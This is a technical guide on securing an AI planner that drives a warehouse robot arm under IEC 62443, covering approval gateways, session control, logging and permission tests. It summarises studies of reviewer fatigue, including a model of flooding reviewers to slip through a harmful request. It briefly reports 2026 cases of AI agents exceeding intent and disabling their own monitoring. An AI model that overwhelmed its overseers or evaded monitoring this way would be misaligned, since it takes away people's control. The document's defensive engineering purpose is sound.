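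At SL 2, the integrator can replace supervisor override with a temporary role. An administrator defines a "recovery operator" role whose holder may move the arm slowly from the panel, and the supervisor keeps a one-time password for it. ISA calls such emergency access a firecall and notes that a review usually follows. The operator has to log out and back in, which takes longer than an override, but the delay is acceptable if the arm has already stopped.

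The gateway cannot provide dual approval for most of the actions in the table, because engineers carry them out directly on the robot controller. The owner can instead divide each job so that it takes two people. If the controller accepts safety changes only in manual mode, the supervisor might keep the key to the mode selector while the engineer knows the password for safety settings. One engineer can make a program change and another can test and sign it.

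The gateway can handle single approvals, such as an engineer's permission for a higher speed. It should show the approver the exact command it will send, not the planner's description of it. The approval should work once, for those values only, and expire after a minute or two. The approval screen must not run on the planner's PC, where the planner might be able to approve its own command.

### How well people review an agent's requests

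People who have to approve many requests miss most of the dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

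An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the check the default in its product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The 113 participants did not work in software. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

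| Who decided when to ask | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked every time | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A language model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The participant, with rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed the decision until a request arrived, when they usually said yes. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the requests that their rules sent them. Even so, a permission table should settle as many commands as possible in advance rather than mark most of them "ask the operator".

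The content of a request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people 12 requests each from an office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes only in combination with earlier steps. Each group of 20 saw a different amount of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
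|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out that it made no difference. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so human approval can't replace the gateway's automatic checks.

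Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involve actions that were approved automatically. Some of these users had turned on a mode that approves everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

#### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability *r* falls after *C* reviews:

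*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests reviewed so far. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every harmful request up to the 25th review, but only 62% after 44 reviews. If a system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker needs only 50 routine actions to cause 44 reviews. If the system sends 26%, the same 50 actions cause 13 reviews, and the reviewer still catches every harmful request.

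This is a model, not a study of people, and its result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. It also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at first, which Anthropic's testers were not. A planner confused by misleading labels could flood an operator with approval requests in the same way, so the gateway should limit how many each task can make.

### How many approvals to ask for

In the example cell, a 33-second approval for every box would cut the rate from 300 boxes an hour to about 80. One approval per pallet adds little time, because 40 boxes take eight minutes to unload. But a continuous eight-hour shift has 60 such pallets, so the operator would receive more than 50 requests.

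The operator should approve the work by entering the goal on a screen that also shows the robot, the conveyor and the limits. One signed request can cover every pallet in a delivery. The gateway should not require further approval before routine commands.

Some evidence suggests that people examine plans more carefully than single actions. Users of Anthropic's assistant rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may have rejected many plans because they were inconvenient, not dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans beforehand and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts.

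Checking a long task partway through can work better than waiting until the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Well-chosen intermediate checks reduced the total time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In the example cell, the operator could check the first few boxes of an unfamiliar type and then let the planner continue.

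Further requests should be for exceptions, such as a higher speed or a damaged box that needs unusual handling. None of these studies involved robot operators, so they don't give an exact number of requests to aim for, but a handful per shift seems reasonable. If the same request keeps coming up, the owner should test the action and either add it to the permission table or refuse it permanently.

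An approval request should describe the result of the command. "Set speed to 1,400 mm/s?" is less useful than "Boxes will move at 1,400 mm/s until the pallet is empty. The operator asked for normal speed." If the operator refuses, the gateway should pause the task until the operator gives a new instruction. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still within the boundary they had set.

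### Ending the planner's session

Three requirements deal with sessions, and each leaves a gap for planners.

**Session lock (2.5)** applies only to human interfaces, so it cannot stop a planner. In the 2018 text, any authorized person can unlock the screen. If an engineer starts a full-speed task and walks away, an operator could unlock the engineer's session and continue with the engineer's rights. Under CENELEC's draft, only someone with the same or higher permissions can unlock it. The pause button must keep working while the screen is locked.

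**Remote session termination (2.6).** From SL 2, a component must offer at least one of three ways to end a remote session: a timeout after inactivity, manual action by a local authority, or manual action by the user who started it. A busy planner sends a command about every 1.2 seconds, so an inactivity timeout will never end its session. A controller could also meet the requirement as worded by letting only the planner end the session. The integrator should therefore ask for a way for the operator to end it. The draft replaces the two manual options with action by any authorized user, which could be the operator or the gateway.

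**Concurrent session control (2.7).** From SL 3, a component must be able to limit how many sessions a user has open on each interface. ISA is concerned that too many sessions can exhaust a component's resources. If a faulty planner used all of a controller's connections, the operator's panel might be unable to connect. A limit of one session also prevents two copies of the planner from commanding the arm at the same time.

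After a network fault, the gateway may still count the planner's broken session as open and refuse a new one because of the session limit. To solve this, the planner regularly sends a "still connected" message, and the gateway closes the session if it receives none for two seconds. The gateway can enforce such a limit in an SL 2 cell too.

Closing a session does not withdraw access, since the planner's program may simply log in again a second later. To remove a planner that is behaving strangely, the owner or operator needs to take these steps in order, preferably with one button:

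1. Pause the arm.
2. Disable the planner's account and revoke its credentials.
3. Close its open sessions.
4. Cancel its task permission and any waiting commands or scripts.

Session integrity (CR 3.8) supports the third step. From SL 2, a component must be able to invalidate the identifier of a closed session, so nobody can reuse it. The gateway's own connection to the robot controller should stay open, because the gateway needs it to pause the arm.

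### When the session ends in mid-motion

CR 3.6, which calls for a predetermined output state when normal operation fails, applies at every security level. ISA suggests four options for that state:

- **Unpowered:** the output switches off.
- **Hold:** the output keeps its last good value.
- **Fixed:** the output takes a value that the owner or an application has chosen.
- **Dynamic:** the component picks one of the other options according to the current state.

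"Hold" needs care with a robot. Holding the last position stops the arm, but holding the last speed keeps it moving.

The supplier defines normal operation and may reasonably include client disconnections in it. CR 3.6 would then not require the robot controller to react when the planner disconnects. The integrator should therefore specify the reaction separately, and the dynamic option suits the example cell best.

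| What the robot is doing | Arm | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without a box | Controlled stop | Stays as it is |
| Closing the gripper on a box | Stays still | Finishes closing |
| Carrying a box | Controlled stop | Stays closed |
| Releasing a box on the conveyor | Stays still | Finishes opening |

A controlled stop is better than freezing the arm's target position, which made the simulated excavator described earlier swing back.

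How the arm stops should also depend on why the session was lost. If the network fails while the arm is carrying a box, the controller can finish the "place box on conveyor" routine and then pause, provided the conveyor is still free, so the operator doesn't have to recover a box in mid-air. If someone has withdrawn the planner's permission, the arm should stop immediately, because the current movement may be the problem.

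The arm keeps moving until the gateway detects that the planner is gone. If the gateway waits two seconds, an arm travelling at 1,000 mm/s could move up to 2 metres. That delay is acceptable for a tested routine that ends by itself, but not for a command such as "move until told to stop". The gateway can also fail, so the robot controller should monitor its connection to the gateway and pause if the connection is lost.

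### Essential functions and the emergency stop

CCSC 1 requires components to follow the constraints in clause 4 of part 3-3, which include supporting essential functions. The operator must therefore still be able to see and control the arm when the planner's access is withdrawn.

In the example cell, the robot controller controls the arm and the planner only chooses what to do next. Without the planner, unloading stops but the operator can still manage the arm. A supplier might still argue that the planner's session is essential, because control is an essential function and ISA accepts that some components may not allow such sessions to end. The integrator should therefore record in the risk assessment that the operator can manage the arm without the planner, so that nobody later uses the exception to keep a faulty planner connected.

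Anyone near the arm may press the emergency stop without a login, an assigned role or an approval, and the signal goes directly to the safety controller.

Pressing the emergency stop does not cancel the planner's permissions. If a task permission is valid until 22:40 and someone resets the stop at 22:25, a planner that has kept retrying its last command could move the arm again immediately. The gateway should cancel the task as soon as the safety status shows an emergency stop, and wait for the operator to request the work again.

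## Logging and testing the permissions

If someone presses the emergency stop because the arm has dropped a box, the owner will want to know which command the planner sent last, who had asked for the work, and whether the gateway should have let the command through. The first two answers should be in the log. For the third, the owner also needs test results showing whether the gateway applies the permission table correctly.

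### What IEC 62443 requires in a log

Requirements 2.8 to 2.12 cover audit records, the entries in a security log. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 contains all five for the control system as a whole, and part 4-2 contains matching versions for components.

| Requirement | What a component must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2.8 Auditable events | Record access control, request errors, control system events, backup and restore, configuration changes, and events in the log itself |
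| 2.9 Audit storage capacity | Set aside enough space and keep working when it is full; from SL 3, warn beforehand |
| 2.10 Response to audit processing failures | Keep essential functions running if logging fails, and respond appropriately |
| 2.11 Timestamps | Record the date and time; from SL 2, synchronize clocks; at SL 4, detect tampering with the time source |
| 2.12 Non-repudiation | Determine whether a given person took an action, if there is a human interface; at SL 4, do the same for software and devices |

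CR 2.8 requires each record to contain the time, source, category, type, event ID and result. ISA explicitly allows the source to be a software process.

None of the six categories clearly covers an ordinary command that the gateway permits. A controller could record the planner's login at 22:10 and its logout at 22:40, with nothing in between, and arguably still comply. Some components keep no security log. SEW-Eurodrive, for example, tells users of its drive to handle event records at system level. The integrator should therefore specify that the gateway records every command, permitted or refused.

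At ten commands per 12-second box, the planner generates 3,000 log records an hour. A device with space for 10,000 records would be full after three hours and 20 minutes, less than half a shift. A planner stuck in a loop that sent 100 refused commands a second would fill it in under two minutes. CENELEC's draft amendment warns that an attacker could cause such a burst to push out older entries. ISA expects components to keep a local buffer but lets them rely on the wider system for most of their storage. At about one kilobyte per record, a day's commands would take up only 72 megabytes on a separate log server.

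If logging fails, a component can overwrite its oldest records or stop recording, but ISA warns that either may destroy evidence. In the example cell, the gateway should store records locally for up to an hour, then refuse movement commands from the planner and call the operator. The operator's own controls must keep working throughout.

The gateway's and controller's clocks need to agree because the planner sends a command about every 1.2 seconds. If the gateway's clock is two seconds ahead, an investigator could match a movement to the wrong command. ISA also advises care with daylight saving time, since an hour of the night shift occurs twice when the clocks go back. Including the offset from universal time in each timestamp distinguishes the two hours. CENELEC's draft would accept other "time-related information" instead of a date and time, which might allow a count of seconds since the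 controller started. The integrator should still require a date and time.

#### Proving which program acted

A log record can list the planner as the source of a command without proving that the planner sent it, because any program with the planner's key would appear under the same name. Only enhancement 1 of CR 2.12, which applies at SL 4, requires such proof for software.

With little extra work, the planner's host program in the example cell can also sign each command, and the gateway can store the signature with the record. The signature proves that someone used the planner's key for that exact command, but another program could have had access to the key. The log also needs protection from changes, which requirement 3.9 covers from SL 2.

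CENELEC's draft would add a new risk by requiring every component, from SL 1 up, to let an authorized user turn off security logging. The planner should never have this permission, and the owner should require two people to turn off logging, as for a change to the gateway's permission table.

### What a planner's log needs as well

The six required fields could show that the gateway refused a command from the planner at 22:17, but not which command or why. This is a complete record for the example cell.

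| Field | Value | Required by CR 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-03T22:17:42.318+01:00 | Yes |
| Source | Planner, cell 1 (software process) | Yes |
| Category | Access control | Yes |
| Type | Planner command | Yes |
| Event ID | 48213 | Yes |
| Result | Refused, nothing sent to the robot | Yes |
| Program and model | Host program 3.2, model version 2026-11-18 | No |
| Task | Task 7: empty pallet 1 | No |
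| Requested by | Night-shift operator 2 | No |
| Command and arguments | Set speed, 1,400 mm/s | No |
| Robot state | Automatic mode, gripper empty, no fault | No |
| Reason | Above the 1,000 mm/s limit for an operator's request | No |
| Permission table | Version 14 | No |

The gateway should write this record, and the planner should not be able to change it. The model version should come from the planner's session credential, and the person's name should come from the signed request, because the planner could report either one wrongly.

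The version of the permission table is easy to leave out of the log. If an engineer raises the operator's limit to 1,500 mm/s a week later, the refusal would look like a fault to anyone who compared it with the new table.

The owner can keep the planner's camera images and text separately, under the same task number. These records may show that a misleading label prompted the request. The planner's explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

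### How to test the permissions

CR 3.3 requires a component to support checks that its security functions work as intended. ISA's examples include "attempting access with an unauthorized account" and confirming that nobody has disabled logging. The component must support such checks during normal operation only at SL 4.

The example with the unauthorized account is useful but too narrow for a planner, which has a valid account. A controller could reject every unknown login and still let the planner load programs. The tester therefore also needs to try forbidden commands from the planner's account.

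Suppliers may not have done this. The test for CR 2.1 on CIP's Linux platform, for example, checks that ordinary users cannot obtain supervisor rights and that the rights they have work properly. But applications built on the platform may have their own authorization, which needs its own tests. CIP also leaves CR 3.3 to whoever builds the product. CENELEC's draft would remove the component version of requirement 3.3, although one of its summary tables still lists it. The integrator should therefore ask for test instructions in the contract.

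If the gateway wrongly forwards a forbidden command during a test, such as "change safety settings", the robot may carry it out. The first run should therefore use a stand-in for the robot controller, a program that accepts and records commands but moves nothing. The tester can then repeat the tests on the real robot, with its settings backed up and nobody inside the fence.

#### The 96 cases

The permission table has 24 commands and three operating modes, which gives 72 combinations to test. Four settings each have a lower and an upper bound. Testing values just below, at and just above each of these eight bounds adds 24 cases.

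| Group | Cases | Gateway should permit | Gateway should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Manual reduced speed | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Manual high speed | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Bounds of the four settings | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 96 | 42 | 54 |

These are the values for the bounds, all tried in automatic mode. The gateway should refuse the first and last value in each row.

| Setting | Around the lower bound | Around the upper bound |
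|---|---|---|
| Speed (mm/s) | 99, 100, 101 | 1,499, 1,500, 1,501 |
| Payload (kg) | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 11.9, 12, 12.1 |
| Gripper force (N) | 49, 50, 51 | 249, 250, 251 |
| Placing height (mm) | 9, 10, 11 | 99, 100, 101 |

Tests at the bounds catch a common programming mistake, writing "less than" where the rule needs "at most". The other limits must not affect the results. Tests of the upper speed limit need a task that an engineer requested, because an operator's limit is 1,000 mm/s. That lower limit should have three more tests. The tests around 50 N need a box of 3 kg or less, because the gateway would correctly refuse such a weak grip on a heavier box.

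A script on the planner's PC can send all the commands with the planner's credential. It should bypass the host program, which would filter out forbidden commands before they reached the gateway. If the script groups the test cases by mode, someone has to turn the mode selector only twice.

A case passes only if all of the following are true:

- The gateway gives the expected answer.
- The controller, or its stand-in, receives the command if the gateway permitted it and nothing otherwise.
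- The log has exactly one new record for the command.
- A refusal has the right reason.

The reason for each refusal matters because a gateway can refuse a command for the wrong reason. If the test task expires halfway through, the gateway will refuse every later command, and the "load a program" test will seem to pass even if the planner's role wrongly allows that command. The 42 permitted cases matter just as much as the 54 refusal cases, because a gateway that refused every command would pass all the refusal cases. The excavator study likewise tested both benign cases and attacks.

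#### Cases beyond the 96

The 96 cases cover the planner's role, its value limits and the operating mode. Each of the other conditions needs at least one case where only that condition fails. The tester can ask the arm to pick up a box when it already holds one, to add a 12 kg box to a conveyor section carrying 48 kg, or to work on a task meant for another robot. The gateway should also refuse movement when the controller reports no operating mode.

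Tests also need to cover malformed values, such as NaN, a missing speed or a payload of "1,2". Fuzzing tools send thousands of unexpected inputs automatically. CENELEC's draft sorts security tests into three grades. Fuzzing without a login belongs to the first grade, and fuzzing with a valid login, including fuzzing of proprietary protocols, starts at the second. Because the planner has a valid login, the gateway needs tests of at least the second grade.

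### Trying to bypass the gateway

A gateway could pass every test case even if the planner had another route to the robot. The tester should therefore try to reach the controller from the planner's PC without going through the gateway.

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scan all the controller's network ports | No port answers |
| Send a movement command directly to the controller's address | No connection |
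| Open the controller's maintenance web page | No connection |
| Save a program in a folder from which the controller loads files | No permission to write |
| Ask the conveyor's PLC to start the arm | The PLC refuses |
| Unplug the gateway while the planner is working | The arm pauses and stays still |

CENELEC's draft also includes a basic port scan among its first-grade tests, and a component passes if it has no undocumented open ports. The example cell needs a stricter rule, because the planner's PC must be unable to reach a robot's remote-control port even if that port is documented.

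The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), a guide for asset owners, warns that network scans have caused some industrial components to fail. The tester should therefore scan only while the arm is stopped. Repeating the attempts while the gateway restarts is also worthwhile, because the gateway may briefly forward traffic before its program is running.

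### When to repeat the tests

In these tests, the script sends each command directly, without the planner's model, so the results depend only on the gateway, the robot and the network. A new model might send more requests to load a program than the old one did, but the gateway should reject them in the same way. If an engineer instead told the planner to load a program and it declined, this would show only how one model responded to one request.

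| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Planner's model or standing instructions | One permitted and one forbidden command, to check the new credential |
| Permission table or gateway software | All 96 cases and the additional conditions |
| Robot controller's software | Everything, with three more cases for each new command |
| Network, firewall or cabling | The attempts to bypass the gateway |
| Gateway restored from a backup | Everything, after checking the version of the permission table |
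| None that anyone knows of | Everything, about once a year |

After a model change, the owner still has to repeat the separate tests of how well the planner unloads boxes. CR 3.3 doesn't set an interval for testing, so the yearly run is only a suggestion. Its main purpose is to find unreported changes, such as a cable a technician left in place.

### How evaluators judge a component

In January 2025, IEC published IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025, a technical specification that sets out a method for evaluating components against part 4-2. CENELEC adopted it unchanged in October. According to the extract on iTeh Standards, the specification is meant to make results repeatable, but it is not a certification scheme and does not prescribe test tools.

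The evaluator first looks at the component's intended environment, the threats to it and the requirements the supplier has selected. The evaluator then uses the supplier's evidence, such as design documents and test results, to judge whether the component meets those requirements.

The specification applies the principle of least privilege to the access rights of "humans, software processes or devices", and the evaluation criteria include it where applicable, so an evaluator has a reason to look at software accounts. The supplier must also state whether the component meets each requirement itself or only with help from the surrounding system. A controller could pass at SL 2 with its limits on software "met by system integration", which in the example cell would mean that a gateway enforces them. The integrator should ask for the supplier's statement and for the evaluator's result on enhancement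 1 of CR 2.1.

Under the evaluation method in CENELEC's draft, the evaluator judges the supplier's tests against the acceptance criteria. The criterion for enhancement 1 covers only human users, so tests of human accounts alone could look sufficient. The evaluator also does not examine the planner's permission table or the cell's wiring, because neither is part of the component.

The method also requires the supplier to have developed the component under part 4-1 at Maturity Level 3 or higher, which may exclude some products. Universal Robots' certificate for part 4-1 is for Maturity Level 2, so it would not be enough on its own. A gateway that an integrator writes for one cell would usually be excluded unless the integrator has a development process at Level 3 or higher. The gateway enforces the whole permission table, yet it may then be the only device in the cell without an evaluation,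 which makes the integrator's own tests more important.

### How evaluators judge a deployed system

The ISASecure scheme for deployed systems, Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA), took effect on 17 February 2026. Its evaluators use parts 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3, according to ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026). An owner can choose a one-time inspection or a three-year certificate, both based on the same criteria.

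Evaluators examine how the owner uses the products' security functions. If a controller has a suitable certificate, they can accept that the function exists and start by checking how the owner has configured it. The evidence can be a document, an observation or a test. For limits on the planner under enhancement 1 of SR 2.1, the published result types suggest these outcomes.

| Situation in the example cell | Likely result |
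|---|---|
| The target is SL 1 | Not required at this level |
| The target is SL 2 and the gateway enforces the table | Met, or covered by a compensating measure |
| The target is SL 2 and nothing limits the planner, but the owner has documented why the risk justifies this | Not required |
| The target is SL 2 and nothing limits the planner, without a justification | Not met, so no certificate |

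In two of these four situations, therefore, the planner can be unrestricted despite the certificate. Anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for the report and look up the result for this enhancement. ACSSA-311, which is free to ISASecure members and on sale to others, details the evidence for each requirement. An owner should check there whether SR 2.1 requires a test or only documents.

Owners with a cloud-based planner may not be able to use the scheme. The ISA Security Compliance Institute excludes cases in which cloud functions can "directly or indirectly make changes to the equipment under control". A cloud model that chooses the arm's next movement seems to fit that description, even with a gateway in between. The example cell could qualify if the model runs on the industrial PC.

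On a large site, evaluators may examine only a representative sample of the security zones. A warehouse could receive a certificate without anyone examining its robot cell, so the owner should ask to have the cell included. Certified sites also have a surveillance check in each of the first two years, which covers changes to the system and a sample of other requirements. The planner's model could change several times between checks.

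The owner has to approve any scan or test that might affect the system, and may be reluctant to let an outsider send forbidden commands to a working robot. Running the 96 cases during a planned stop, with the evaluator watching, is a reasonable compromise.

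## Harm a planner can do within its permissions

Even if the gateway in the example cell passed all 96 tests, the planner could still ruin a night's work with the 14 commands it is allowed to use. Use control keeps users from exceeding their privileges. The strongest objection to relying on it is that it does almost nothing to stop users from using those privileges badly.

The objection is slightly overstated, because FR2 also calls for monitoring how users exercise their privileges, and its audit requirements supply the records. But FR2 doesn't require anyone to judge whether a permitted command was sensible. A company can count on a human operator's training and common sense to fill that gap, but with a planner it needs another way to fill it.

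### Authorized, safe and intended commands

Let *A* be the set of commands that the gateway would permit at a given moment. Let *S* be the commands that would injure nobody and damage nothing if the arm carried them out at that moment. Let *I* be the commands that the person who gave the goal wants, given what that person knows. The owner wants the arm to carry out only commands that belong to all three sets. Use control guarantees only *A*, so the harm that remains possible comes from

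*A* \ (*S* ∩ *I*)

which means the permitted commands that are unsafe, unintended or both.

| Authorized | Safe | Intended | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pick up the next box |
| Yes | Yes | No | Pause for 30 seconds after every box |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lift a box whose base has torn where nobody can see it |
| Yes | No | No | Declare a payload of 2 kg for a 10 kg box |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reach for a box that has fallen beside the pallet |
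| No | Yes | No | Unload a second pallet that nobody mentioned |
| No | No | Yes | Run at 2,000 mm/s because the operator is behind schedule |
| No | No | No | Raise the arm's safety limits after misreading a label |

The gateway blocks all four unauthorized commands, including the useful attempt to reach the fallen box. It allows the pauses, the torn box and the false payload, just as the operating system allowed the overwriting in Hardy's confused-deputy case.

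A human operator could easily have lifted the torn box too, but the false payload and the pauses are more typical of software that acts on a misreading of a scene and repeats the mistake without getting tired or suspicious.

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases of agents going beyond what people intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of them, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers others at OpenAI. These cases involved software and websites, not robots, and some of the agents worked around restrictions instead of staying within them.

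### A payload that is within limits and wrong

Suppose the label on a 10 kg box gives the weight of one item inside, 2 kg, and the planner declares that as the payload. The permission table allows any payload from 0 to 12 kg, so the gateway forwards the command.

According to Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* (2019), the company's arms use the declared payload and centre of gravity to control the joint motors, and wrong values can cause incorrect movements, protective stops, damage and unsafe operation. In the example cell, the controller's calculation would leave out 8 kg. If the box is 1 m out from the shoulder joint, that joint needs about 78 newton metres more torque than the controller calculates. The controller can correct the error as it appears, but the arm may already have sagged at the start of the lift, and it may overshoot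 its target when it brakes.

ABB's *Operating manual* (2021) for its OmniCore controllers lists overshooting, less accurate paths and a risk of overloading the arm's structure among the common consequences of wrong load data. For one of its arms, the IRB 14050, ABB's *Product specification* (2020) also lists the motors and gearboxes as at risk. The warranty does not cover a robot that runs with incorrect load data. A planner that for months declares weights that are too low could therefore wear out an arm at the owner's expense without causing an accident.

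The best outcome of a wrongly declared payload is a protective stop, because the box stays in the gripper and someone has a reason to check the setting. This can happen when the declared payload is too low, which makes the box's own weight look like a collision. Universal Robots' *CODE 162* lists a wrongly specified mass or centre of gravity as the likely cause of the stop. A declared payload that is too high can instead hide a real collision.

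Worse, the wrong value outlasts the planner's permission to set it. If an engineer selects manual mode while the arm is holding the box, the gateway refuses any further settings from the planner, but the controller still has the payload set to 2 kg. ABB warns that wrong load data can let the arm exceed the speed limit that protects the engineer in manual reduced speed mode. Universal Robots' *C156 Wrong payload or mounting detected* warns that the robot may also move unexpectedly when someone guides it by hand. The engineer should therefore check the declared payload before going near the arm, and the cell's instructions should include that step.

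A planner can know the correct weight of the box and still declare the wrong payload. In a worked example from Universal Robots, a 0.8 kg gripper picks up a 1.35 kg workpiece, so the program has to declare the sum, 2.15 kg. The centre of gravity also moves from 52 mm to 132 mm from the end of the arm. A range check would accept 1.35 kg, which leaves out the gripper. It would also accept 2.15 kg with the old centre of gravity, which would make the controller treat the weight as 80 mm closer to the arm than it is.

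### Pauses that nobody needs

The permission table lets the planner pause the arm any number of times in automatic mode, because the arm should stop when the planner's assessment is uncertain. Suppose a strip of loose tape hangs in front of the camera, and the planner misidentifies it as someone's sleeve. Nobody is in danger, but the planner pauses the arm for 30 seconds after each box, and no command breaks a rule. Each box now takes 42 seconds instead of 12, so the cell moves about 86 boxes an hour instead of 300.

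A badly timed pause can also strain the robot. Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) warns that a wait between two fast moves can create high forces and trigger a protective stop, and recommends an instruction that slows the arm first. Universal Robots prohibits resetting these stops automatically, so somebody has to find the cause each time. In the example cell, the tested "pause the arm" routine should include the controlled slowdown, so the planner cannot choose a harsher stop.

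The gateway should carry out every pause, because refusing pauses beyond a set limit could let the arm hit somebody. It should also count the pauses and, after perhaps five in one task, end the task and call the operator, who will probably notice the tape.

### Why least privilege fits a planner poorly

Least privilege works when someone can list a user's duties before granting permissions. The planner in the example cell has two narrow duties, so its permission table could be short. But an owner who pays for a general planner will want to use it for other jobs.

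Suppose the owner adds four jobs over a year. The planner keeps one standing role, and an engineer adds the missing commands to it for each new job.

| Job | Commands the job needs | Commands added to the role | Size of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload boxes | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Retrieve a fallen box | 12 | 1: move gripper to any position | 15 |
| Calibrate a new gripper | 10 | 2: move joints to given angles, change the tool definition | 17 |
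| Set up a new type of box | 9 | 2: load a program, edit a program | 19 |
| Diagnose a gripper fault | 10 | 2: clear a fault, reassign inputs and outputs | 21 |

The average job needs 11 commands, but the planner now has 21 of the 24 during every job. While it unloads boxes, which is most of the time, it has seven commands it doesn't need. The engineer had a good reason to add each command and has no obvious reason to remove one, because the job that needs it may come up again next month. An assessor who compares the role with the planner's written duties will find that they match.

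The role also allows combinations of commands that no job requires. The 21 commands form 210 pairs, and for 59 of them, none of the five jobs uses both commands. One of these pairs is editing a program and clearing a fault. With both, the planner could put a mistake into a program, clear the resulting fault and carry on before anyone has looked at the arm.

A planner with five jobs still has a finite list of duties. If people can ask it for anything the arm can do, its duty is "whatever someone asks", and it needs every privilege to perform that duty. An owner could then comply with least privilege on paper without excluding any commands. In practice, whoever types the goal decides the planner's duties, often in one vague sentence.

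CR 2.1 bases enforcement on "assigned responsibilities" but does not specify when to assign them. An integrator can therefore assign them for each task, which is the best way to handle a role whose permissions keep growing.

### What other safeguards catch and miss

When permissions are issued per task, the planner has 14 commands while it unloads boxes and nine while it sets up a new type of box. It never has the editing and fault-clearing commands at the same time. But the payload setting and the pause both belong to the unloading task, so the planner can misuse them as before. A time limit may not help. The example permission in the section on task limits is valid for 30 minutes and 40 boxes, and at 42 seconds per box the planner finishes in 28 minutes. A limit of 12 minutes would have caught the delay, since the job normally takes eight.

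Somebody also has to write each permission. Chepuri and Srivastava, whose AuthGuard-R grants authority one mission at a time, note that a signed policy can be too broad and that a signature does not prove a mission is safe or correctly written. Judging by the approval studies, an operator who confirms 30 different permissions a day may start confirming them without reading them.

Narrowing the routines is the only one of the four safeguards that can rule out a false payload completely, provided the "pick up box" routine sets the value from a working scale. The planner still chooses what to do and when. For example, if workers load a van straight from the conveyor and the planner sends all the light boxes first, the heavy ones will end up on top of them. A routine could fix the order as well, but each decision moved into a tested routine leaves less for the planner to do, and an owner who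 moves enough of them has an ordinary robot program and no need for a planner.

An independent safety controller is the best protection for people because it works even if the planner, the gateway and the task permission are all wrong. It does much less to protect the goods and the schedule, because pausing the arm or misplacing a box doesn't break a speed or force limit. The controller is also not fully independent if the planner can change a value that affects how well the arm keeps to a limit, and ABB's warning about payload and reduced speed suggests that this can happen.

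Monitoring can reveal harm that no rule forbids. ABB's controller continuously compares the load with the expected load and logs an event if the load is higher. This would reveal that the box weighs more than the declared 2 kg, but only after the arm has picked it up and someone has read the log. The gateway could read the log automatically and pause the arm.

To catch the needless pauses, the owner could set an alarm for any ten minutes in which the cell moves fewer than 250 boxes an hour. With 30-second pauses, the cell moves about 14 boxes in that time instead of 50, and the alarm goes off. With two-second pauses, it moves about 257 boxes an hour, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though the cell falls about 340 boxes behind over an eight-hour shift. A stricter alarm would catch this but would also go off whenever a pallet had awkward boxes.

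*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of control systems that use cloud services, describes a similar problem with falsified data. An attacker can push the system towards bad decisions with false values that remain statistically plausible. The review concludes that detection has to consider the system's purpose as well as look for unusual data. For the example cell, that means monitoring both the planner's pattern of commands and the number of boxes delivered intact and in the right order.

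The table compares the safeguards on five harms from the example cell.

| Harm | Task permissions | Narrower routines | Safety controller | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payload | No effect | Prevent it if the routine weighs the box | Limits some consequences | Detects it after the lift begins |
| Needless pauses | End the task if the time limit is tight | No effect | No effect | Detects long ones |
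| Hidden tear in a box | No effect | Help if the routine tests the box first | Protects people only if they trigger a sensor | Detects it after the box falls |
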